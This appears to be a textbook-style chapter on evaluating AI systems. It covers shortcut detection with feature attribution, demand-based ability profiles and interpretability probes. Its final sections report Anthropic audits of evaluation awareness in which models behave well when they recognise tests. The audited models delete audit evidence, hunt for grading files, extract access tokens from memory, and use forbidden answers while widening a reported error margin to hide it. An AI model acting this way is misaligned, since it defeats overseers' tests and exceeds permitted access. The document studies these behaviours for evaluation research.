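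A search can also find weaknesses that don't exist. Suppose a system passes 70% of every kind of task, and a tree contains 200 groups of 20 tasks each. Each group has about a 1.7% chance of nine or fewer passes, so the evaluator should expect three or four groups to have a success rate below 50% by chance. A language model will give each of these groups a sensible name, because the tasks in a group have something in common. Burnell and colleagues warned about this danger, and the evaluator should confirm a suspected weakness on results that the search didn't use.

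### When demands rise together

Many demands are correlated, and this makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a failure. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the ratings for abstraction are strongly correlated with those for logical reasoning and for the three scales about monitoring one's own thinking. An invented example with two levels per demand illustrates the problem:

| Logic demand | Abstraction demand | Questions | Correct |
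|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| High | Low | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Low | High | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| High | High | 90 | 36 (40%) |

Abstraction halves the success rate, and logic makes no difference. But an evaluator who looks only at logic will find 76 correct answers out of 100 when logic demand is low and 44 out of 100 when it is high, so logic appears to be a serious weakness. Only the 20 questions in the middle rows separate the two explanations, and that is too few for a firm conclusion.

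Excluding questions with a higher rating on another scale doesn't solve this, because the 90 questions in the last row have equally high ratings on both scales and count towards both curves. An ability level doesn't depend on how many questions there are at each level, but it does depend on which other demands those questions make. Zhou and colleagues describe it as independent of which questions are in the benchmark, though the supplement acknowledges that the curves depend on the correlations between demands. The solution is to write more questions that make a high demand on one ability and low demands on the rest.

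### Are these the right scales?

The 18 scales come from a list of abilities that researchers compiled from psychology, animal cognition and AI. The designers split some of these abilities, dropped those that don't apply to text and added the knowledge scales. Other experts would have chosen different scales, and an evaluator can only get explanations in terms of the ones that were chosen.

Zhou and colleagues compared their scales with two existing classifications, including Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational tasks into six levels from recalling knowledge to evaluating it. Predictions based on each classification had an AUROC of just 0.66 on known tasks. This suggests that the new scales capture information the others miss, but it doesn't establish that each of the 18 measures a separate ability. The six most useful ratings predict success on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19.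 Even a single rating of overall difficulty reaches 0.70, against 0.75 for the full set. Much of the predictive power on new benchmarks therefore seems to come from knowing roughly how hard a question is.

If an evaluator only needs predictions, this hardly matters, and they could reasonably use the version that takes fewer resources. It matters a lot for explanation, because knowing that a question was hard doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

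### Does a low ability explain a failure?

If an evaluator estimates a system's logical reasoning from a set of logic questions, and then attributes its failures on those questions to weak logical reasoning, the explanation only restates the results. The explanation is more informative if the estimate comes from different tasks. For example, an evaluator might predict that a system that did badly on logic puzzles will also fail at checking contracts for contradictions, and this prediction could turn out to be wrong. The tests on new benchmarks are of this kind, so the profiles do more than restate the results.

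Zhou and colleagues go further and call their explanations causal. The predictive results don't support that, because they come from comparing different questions, which differ in many ways besides how much they demand of one ability. A stronger test would be to rewrite a failed task so that it demands less of one ability but is otherwise the same. In the example with four abilities, the evaluator would lower the second demand from 4 to 1. If the system then usually succeeds, but still fails when the original task is run again, the low ability is a good explanation. If it also fails the rewritten task, the cause is something else.

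Successes need the same caution, because a demand rating describes what a question requires of someone who solves it in the intended way, and a system may solve it differently. On the text version of ConceptARC, 99 of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, and all of them would count as successes on an abstraction curve. Atypicality ratings are meant to allow for memorised answers, but they are GPT-4o's estimates of how unusual a question is and are not based on what the tested system saw in training. An evaluator should therefore check how the system reached a sample of its correct answers, especially at the highest demand levels, where a few shortcuts can noticeably raise the curve.

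## Finding shortcuts by asking which parts of the input mattered

Some AI systems give an evaluator little to read. An image classifier, for example, returns a label with no log or stated reason. To check how it reached its correct answers, an evaluator can use feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Most of the evidence on whether this exposes shortcuts comes from older image and text classifiers, which researchers tested between 2016 and 2022.

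### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. The evaluator covers one part of the input, runs the system again and measures how much the output changes. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a horse (the numbers are invented):

| Part covered | Probability of "horse" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | – |
| The horse | 0.82 | 0.08 |
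| The rider | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| A photographer's tag in the corner | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Each part's contribution is the original probability minus the new one, and a heatmap shows these contributions as colours over the image. In this example, the classifier depends far more on the tag than on the horse. The hint tests apply the same idea to text by comparing a model's answers with and without a planted hint.

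Covering one part at a time can miss a cue that has a substitute. Suppose either the tag or a wooden hurdle is enough for the classifier to recognize the class. The probability it gives that class is 0.90 with both visible, 0.88 with only one and 0.20 with neither. Covering either one lowers the probability by just 0.02, so both look unimportant.

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, deals with this by averaging a part's contribution over the orders in which the parts could be added. Adding the tag first raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.88, and adding it second raises it from 0.88 to 0.90. The tag's score is therefore (0.68 + 0.02)/2 = 0.35. The hurdle also gets 0.35, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.70.

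*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which greys out random combinations of patches in an image and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, giving more influence to the versions closest to the original image. Each patch's weight in the sum is its score. LIME can't explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no single patch contains the sepia tone.

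A gradient map shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. This is slightly different from showing which pixels mattered, and it requires access to the model's internals. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) includes gradient maps for a network that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The maps were strongest around the ball, where a change in its position would matter most, rather than on the ball itself.

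### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first looked at ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions.

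After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. So the explanations helped, although almost half the students had already suspected snow from the examples alone. The experiment had no sound classifier for comparison, so we can't tell whether the students had learned to recognise a bad classifier or had just become more suspicious.

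A text experiment in the same paper is closer to a real evaluation, because nobody had planted the fault. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity scored 94.0% on its test set. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers removed many such words and trained a second version, then tested both on web pages about the same subjects:

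| Classifier | Newsgroup test set | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| With header words and similar cues removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

An evaluator who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both classifiers to people recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, and most picked the better one. However, comparing two classifiers is easier than judging one alone, and evaluators don't always have a second one.

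### The tag on the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see a face. Researchers now use his name for models that solve a task through an unintended cue.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a model by comparing two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

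The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the output, dividing it among the inputs to each layer in turn. If a unit has a score of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed in a ratio of 2 to 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The division continues back to the pixels, whose scores add up to the output.

The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher classifier's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this in the years since the benchmark appeared. To confirm that the tag mattered, the researchers removed it from a horse photograph, and the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the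 network's output.

Looking through heatmaps one by one takes too long for a whole benchmark, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Cluster them, so that images with similar heatmaps fall into the same group.
4. Use a statistical measure of how well the groups separate to select a few for a person to inspect.

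For the Fisher classifier's horse photographs, this produced four groups. The classifier used the horse and rider in one group, the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition in another, and the source tag in the last two, one of upright photographs and one of wide photographs.

Clustering also exposed a fault in the network that had looked sound. The researchers had padded the edges of aeroplane photographs, usually with plain blue sky, to make them square, and the network used this padding as a cue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

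Accuracy could not have revealed either fault, because the test photographs had the same tags and padding as the training photographs. The evaluator learned that the Fisher classifier's horse score lacked internal validity. The two classifiers would probably also differ on new photographs, though Lapuschkin and colleagues did not measure by how much.

### When nobody suspects the cue

A tag or a patch of snow is easy to recognise once a heatmap highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would also reveal a cue that the user had no reason to suspect. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

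The researchers checked that each flawed model used its cue by adding the cue to images of other classes. The prediction had to change to the class linked to the cue more than 85% of the time for a flawed model and less than 10% of the time for a sound one.

The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when a flawed model used it, but they often highlighted it for sound models too. The table shows how closely each kind of heatmap for dog photographs containing the tag matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. A value above 0.75 means high similarity.

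| Heatmap method | Model that uses the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A highlighted tag was therefore very weak evidence that the dog classifier relied on it. The methods separated the two kinds of model somewhat better on the X-rays, but did poorly on background blur by every measure.

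Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible false cues. Besides SmoothGrad, participants saw one of two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. Influence functions list the training examples that most affected an output. The table gives median ratings.

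| Explanation | Unwarned, sound model | Unwarned, flawed model | Warned, sound model | Warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants were not warned, no group clearly rejected the flawed model, although its median rating was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without an explanation. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV rejected it. They had an advantage because TCAV requires someone to name the suspected concept in advance.

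*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion and argues that some explanations may work even for unknown cues. The aeroplane padding supports this view, because nobody suspected it before the clustering. Adebayo and colleagues mostly tested whether individual explanations reveal a fault, whereas clustering looks for patterns across a whole dataset. But the padding is only one success, and we can't infer from it how many other cues clustering would miss.

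### Three practical scenarios

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heatmaps helped people understand a classifier well enough to predict its answers. The study recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images and the classifier's predictions for them, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers on seven new images without heatmaps. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. One group's heatmaps highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier.

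The husky and wolf task used a classifier that relied on the background. In the leaf task, participants had to work out how a classifier distinguished two plant families that people can't easily tell apart. The fox task used a standard classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The figures below are averages over the three sessions, calculated from the published results.

| Participants saw | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
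|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map from a late layer) | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Heatmaps helped with the biased classifier and, to a lesser extent, with the leaves. On the foxes, none of the six methods tested did better than no explanation, not even Grad-CAM, which was best at exposing the reliance on the background. A method that works in one evaluation may therefore be useless in another.

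This is probably because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts. Snow and grass look different, so highlighting the background is enough to show what the classifier uses. Highlighting a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier uses its shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes, which fits this explanation, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

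These participants had no warning about the husky classifier either, yet the heatmaps helped them. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples they saw, which may have alerted them to the fault. Someone evaluating a system with 95% accuracy would typically see far fewer mistakes. Predicting a classifier's answers is also a different task from deciding whether to deploy it.

Colin and colleagues also compared the methods' usefulness to people with their scores on a standard faithfulness test, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how much the classifier's confidence drops. Some of the methods that scored best on this test helped people least. An evaluator who will read the maps by eye therefore can't choose a method by its faithfulness score alone.

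### Explanations that reassure

An explanation can also make people more confident without helping them decide. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations, but that doesn't mean they chose better films. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study in which heatmaps helped people no more than similar training images did.

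Influence functions can give false reassurance. Suppose a flawed model is given a child's hand X-ray with a hospital tag. The training examples that most influenced its prediction will tend to be other tagged X-rays, all from the correct age group. An evaluator who checks only the age group will take this as a good sign, although the model may have matched the X-rays by their tags.

However, the participants who saw influence functions did not become overconfident. They gave both the sound and the flawed model a median rating of 3, while unwarned participants without an explanation gave both a 4. An explanation that raises or lowers every rating by the same amount doesn't help people choose between models. Researchers who measure only trust can't detect this problem unless they include a sound model.

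### Questioning a model instead of justifying it

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) argue that research on explanations has confused two purposes. One is to justify outputs to users such as patients or bank customers, usually with the aims of trust and simplicity. The other is to help developers and auditors find faults, which they think has received too little attention. They accept that explanations can give laypeople unfounded trust in a system, but see this as a problem with justification, not with using explanations to find faults.

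They also deny that user studies are the ultimate test of an explanation method. A tool for expert radiologists may look useless when tested on inexperienced students, and customers never see the explanations that a developer uses for debugging. This is a fair point about whom to test, but if a person has to read the heatmaps, the evaluator still needs evidence that the intended users read them correctly, and half of the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had trained models themselves.

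The heatmap of the horse photograph was useful because it suggested something to test. The sensible-looking heatmaps were much less informative, because the network that seemed to recognise aeroplanes was also using the padding. Evaluators should therefore treat a heatmap as a source of suspicions and check each one by changing the input.

Suppose a heatmap suggests that a classifier uses a source tag. The evaluator adds the tag to 200 car photographs that the classifier labels correctly, and the label changes to "horse" on 180 of them (90%). A plain patch of the same size in the same place changes only 6 labels (3%). This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the tag and isn't just reacting to any change in that part of the image. The evaluator can then remove the tags from the horse photographs in the test set and report the new score beside the old one. If adding the tag changes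 only 8 labels instead of 180, the heatmap was probably misleading, or the classifier uses the tag only in combination with something else, such as grass.

### Why input scores say little about an agent's run

*From Features to Actions* compares attribution with log-based diagnosis. Attribution worked fairly well on a task with a single answer, deciding whether a job advertisement was for an IT position. The ranking of important words stayed similar when the researchers slightly changed the input, with a correlation of 0.86 for a simple classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network.

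For agents, an LLM judge read each run's log without being shown whether the run had succeeded, and checked for six kinds of violation. On τ-Bench Airline, the clearest warning sign was the agent losing track of the task's state, for example by acting on outdated information. The judge found this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

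The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the six labels and used SHAP to find which labels mattered most. The top three were failing to follow the user's intent, losing track of the state and using tools incorrectly. This ranking gives the size of each label's effect but not its direction. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so a developer using the ranking might start with a problem that rarely causes failures. The ranking also doesn't identify the step where a particular run went wrong.

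This is weaker evidence against attribution than it may appear, because the researchers applied SHAP only to labels that the judge had extracted from the logs, not to the agents' inputs. The data also have problems. The percentages for the airline runs imply 31 successes in 50, but the paper's summary of results lists 28. Kirgis and colleagues judged half of the airline tasks faulty, so some of the failures may not be the agent's fault. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent chose the wrong tool only in failed runs, but only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded. Even if tool choice had no effect on success, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run contained this violation.

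Input scores will probably help little on a long run, because an attribution explains one output and an agent produces many, each of which becomes part of the input to later steps. In the run about film rankings, an attribution for the final answer would probably highlight the count from step 16. That would be accurate, but the evaluator would still have to find out why the count was wrong. A second attribution at step 16 might show which rows of the table influenced the list, but not that the agent had wrongly left out a film. If an agent fails because it never looked something up, the missing information isn't in the input, so it can't receive a score.

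The number of model calls also grows quickly. Covering each of 50 parts of the input in turn, at every step of a 100-step run, takes 5,000 extra calls, and more if the agent's choices vary between attempts. Finding a suspect step in the log first and using attribution only there takes far fewer. For instance, if an agent cancelled the wrong booking, the evaluator could remove one search result from the agent's input at that step and check, over several attempts, whether it still cancels the same booking.

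## Looking inside the model during an evaluation

The reason for a model's behaviour may not appear in its input or in anything it writes. An evaluator who can read and change the model's internal state can look for the reason there. The most developed use of this approach so far is to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

### Activations, probes, steering and features

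A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a large model, each list contains thousands of numbers. A property such as "this text is in French" usually corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers, which researchers call a direction.

A probe looks for one such direction. A simple way to build one is to compare the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Suppose there are only three numbers per token (all values here are invented). The average is (3, 1, 2) on prompts that describe a test and (1, 2, 2) on similar prompts that don't. The direction is the difference:

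v = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 2, 2) = (2, −1, 0)

To score a new prompt, the evaluator multiplies each of its activations by the corresponding number in v and adds the results. The two averages score 5 and 0, so 2.5 is a reasonable threshold. A prompt with activations (3, 2, 1) scores 6 − 2 + 0 = 4, so the probe classifies it as a test.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. Subtracting v from (3, 2, 1) gives (1, 3, 1), which scores −1, and the model continues from the altered activations. If its behaviour changes, the direction can influence that behaviour, whereas the probe alone shows only that the information is present.

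A probe can find only a property that the evaluator has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, without labels. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, for example, a feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" responds to false statements and made-up terms and promotes words like "fake" and "fraud". Such a label is only a guess about what the feature represents, and a language model often writes it.

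### From a hypothesis to a test on new data

Lee and colleagues give an example that shows why measuring and steering are not enough. A system translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the system chose the masculine. An evaluator wants to know whether it did so because the sentence was about a doctor, which would be a bias. The investigation has four steps:

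1. **State a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong.** A certain neuron (a single unit of the network) encodes "doctor" and makes the system choose the masculine.
2. **Measure it.** In this toy example, every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active for all of them and for nobody else.
3. **Intervene.** The evaluator switches the neuron off, and "el" becomes "la". The neuron therefore controls the article.
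4. **Test it on different data.** The evaluator tries sentences in which "doctor" and "male" no longer go together.

The hypothesis passes steps 2 and 3 but may still be false, because a neuron that encodes "male" would give the same results. Only the two middle rows of this table separate the readings:

| Input | If the neuron encodes "doctor" | If the neuron encodes "male" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost his stethoscope | Active | Active |
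| The nurse lost his stethoscope | Inactive | Active |
| The doctor lost her stethoscope | Active | Inactive |
| The nurse lost her stethoscope | Inactive | Inactive |

If the neuron is active for both sentences, it responds to either property. If it is active for neither, it requires both properties.

Lee and colleagues say that under the "male" reading, the neuron's role in choosing the article does not imply bias, but the system as a whole could still be biased. If the neuron is active for the original sentence, which mentions no gender, something earlier in the network must have introduced "male", perhaps the word "doctor" or a general preference for the masculine. The evaluator could find out by replacing "doctor" with other professions and leaving the gender unspecified.

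### Three standards for a claim about mechanism

Lee and colleagues argue that internal evidence can be a form of evaluation if claims about it are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They connect each standard to a different use.

A falsifiable claim, which a test could prove wrong, allows debugging. Lee and colleagues cite a model for knee X-rays that first predicts medical concepts chosen by experts and then bases its output on them. When experts corrected the concepts, the model's performance improved significantly. If the corrections had made no difference, the explanation would have been wrong. SAE features rarely allow such a clear test. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours or have different effects on similar inputs. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one is the cause.

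A claim is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and on somewhat different inputs. Evaluators can use such claims to detect a faulty mechanism behind a correct answer. This would help, for example, when the model's task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets for this task, a model can often find the right answer from only one of the sentences. But a later study found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use this shortcut. A benchmark can therefore contain a shortcut, as the fake-news collection did, without every model relying on it.

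Predictive claims would let evaluators anticipate failures that nobody has seen. For example, if no one had noticed gender bias in translation, an evaluator might find that the directions for gender and profession overlap inside the model, predict mistakes about female doctors, and write test sentences to check. This is the most ambitious use and is still largely a proposal. Lee and colleagues don't choose among several ways of measuring the overlap, although each predicts different failures.

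Four families of methods were rated against the three standards, and none met all of them. The families include concept bottleneck models, the kind used for the knee X-rays, and attention maps, which show the parts of a text that a model draws on.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
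| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are summary judgements, and how a researcher uses a method can matter as much as the method itself. For example, a vague label for an SAE feature is hard to refute, but a researcher can easily test a prediction that suppressing the feature will change a particular behaviour.

The "No" for the reproducibility of SAEs is based partly on a study of refusals. Researchers used a model's activations on chat data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model received ordinary web text. An evaluator who used this feature to look for refusals in an agent that reads web pages could therefore get a reading of zero either because the agent is not refusing or because the feature does not work on that kind of text.

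### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the test?

In 2025, Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, this was the first such audit of a frontier language model. As training progressed, the model's outputs more often stated that it was being tested, and harmful behavior was rare in those cases. Its good test results might therefore not carry over to real use.

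Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test could miss runs in which it recognises the test without saying so. It would also leave very little data. On 100 artificial scenarios that tempt an agent into misconduct, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the test more than 80% of the time, so fewer than 20 runs would remain. Even if none of 20 runs showed misconduct, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

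Anthropic looked for internal signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test. It compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in a version of the model saved early in training with those in the final model. The ten features whose activation had increased most on tests of misconduct included some for fake, fictional or machine-generated content. For the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features couldn't simply reflect something the model had already written.

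They then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Misconduct here means actions such as deleting evidence for an audit.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions the test | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with steering | Misconduct by the older Sonnet 4, without steering |
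|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so Anthropic also steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of the test by a smaller amount and produced no misconduct. If Anthropic tried each feature on all 100 scenarios, that is zero cases in 1,000 runs, so disturbance alone is an unlikely explanation. But this control matches only the SAE features. The four directions from prompt pairs had different strengths, and Anthropic ran no equivalent control for them.

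*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of a proposal for more practical interpretability research, gives the steered figure of 8% too much weight as an estimate by calling it more believable than 0%. The 8% is close to the highest result from 14 directions, at strengths that Anthropic had tuned to make the effects as visible as possible. Steering also takes the model out of its normal state and may have damaged its reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such misconduct. The experiment is good evidence that the 0% depended partly on evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show what the rate would be in real use.

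The claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaves better than Sonnet 4 holds up well. Even Sonnet 4.5's worst result under steering was below Sonnet 4's 11%. Sonnet 4 may also have recognised some of the tests, in which case its rate would be higher without that awareness.

Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not how much it normally does. To find out, Anthropic took 1,000 unsteered responses from the early snapshot and tried to predict misconduct from the strength of the features. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain little of why the model misbehaved in some runs and not others.

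### Unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Internal checks soon became a regular part of Anthropic's evaluations. In February 2026, Anthropic tried SAE features and several newer methods as practical tools for evaluating Claude Opus 4.6. Later that year, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated how often the model represented its situation as a test without saying so.

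Anthropic mainly used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe a single token's activations in words. It applied the verbalizer to the token just before each of the model's replies in simulated conversations, after removing those that openly mentioned an evaluation. It found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%, most of them unspoken. In one conversation, Mythos Preview inferred that a credit-union customer might be suicidal and offered a crisis line number. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as a real person, but the verbalizer's output described the exchange as a safety test.

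For comparison, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 replies from its own staff's coding sessions, and it flagged seven, or about 0.3%. The verbalizer therefore doesn't report tests everywhere, but a coding session has little in common with a conversation about suicide. Real conversations with equally high stakes would be a better comparison, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms may be more common there.

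The verbalizer can also produce made-up details. Anthropic built a separate probe from prompts with and without phrases like "this is a test", and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Because both are meant to measure the same property, this suggests that at least one of them is unreliable, so the 7.6% figure is uncertain. The evidence is stronger for replies that both instruments flagged.

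Steering gave a result similar to Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misconduct, mainly by making the model more willing to help people with harmful requests. The misconduct rate stayed below that of Opus 4.6 without steering. The random controls this time came from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These controls had smaller or no significant effects.

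The problem persists in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant and partly unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5. It also reported that month that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models.

### Using features to investigate misconduct

Features can also help an evaluator choose which logs to read. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic tracked features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating, and flagged logs where one of these features was stronger than in 99% of a reference set. A Claude-based program grouped the flagged logs and removed groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying of the remaining logs. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its task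 would be graded.

However, a feature's label can suggest the wrong effect. An early version of Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract access tokens from a running program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading the memory.

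Anthropic generated the next steps again with the feature at different strengths and found that both strengthening and weakening it reduced the search. Strengthening it made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse, while weakening it led the model to continue with ordinary methods. An evaluator who assumed that the feature drives the search would have wrongly expected strengthening it to make the search more common. In some other situations, moderate strengthening increased misconduct and further strengthening reduced it. An evaluator should therefore try several strengths in both directions before claiming to know what a feature does.

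Evidence from steering is stronger when it matches what happens without steering. Anthropic took logs in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. They cut each log off just before that action and let the model continue. Steering towards calm or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in logs without steering, where directions for positive emotions were stronger before destructive actions and those for caution were weaker.

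Internal evidence may also help distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. In another log, the model was instructed not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it. It also widened its reported margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic concludes that the search was probably a genuine accident. That is plausible, but nobody knows how often these features miss a deliberate search, so their inactivity is weak evidence. The distinction doesn't affect the score, because the model took the answer from the forbidden records in either case.

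### The dead salmon problem

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on model internals has a similar problem. Heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on a network have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on a randomised version of BERT, a small language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than guessing.

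A probe can succeed even on a network with random weights, because the network still passes on information about its input. The words "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations whatever the weights are, and the probe can learn the difference. Similarly, a probe for evaluation awareness trained on prompts with and without the words "this is a test" may detect only those words, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the model treats the situation as a test.

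The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network. If B is the number of randomised networks and m is the number that do at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

estimates how surprising the real result would be if the network's training had contributed nothing. Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the real model, and 3 of 100 randomised networks also reach at least 80%. Then p = 4/101 ≈ 0.04. With 20 networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so even 20 can be enough to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

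The paper applied this test to three earlier kinds of finding:

| What the probe had to predict | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer is clearly better | No layer is significantly better |
| A word's part of speech (BERT) | Large advantage | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Where a place is on the map (Pythia-160M) | Better even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

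The first row means that the probe's accuracy was no evidence that BERT had learned to work out whether a review is positive, though it doesn't mean that BERT ignores this. Probes can therefore deserve the "Yes" for reproducibility from Lee and colleagues and still mislead, because a probe may detect the same words every time.

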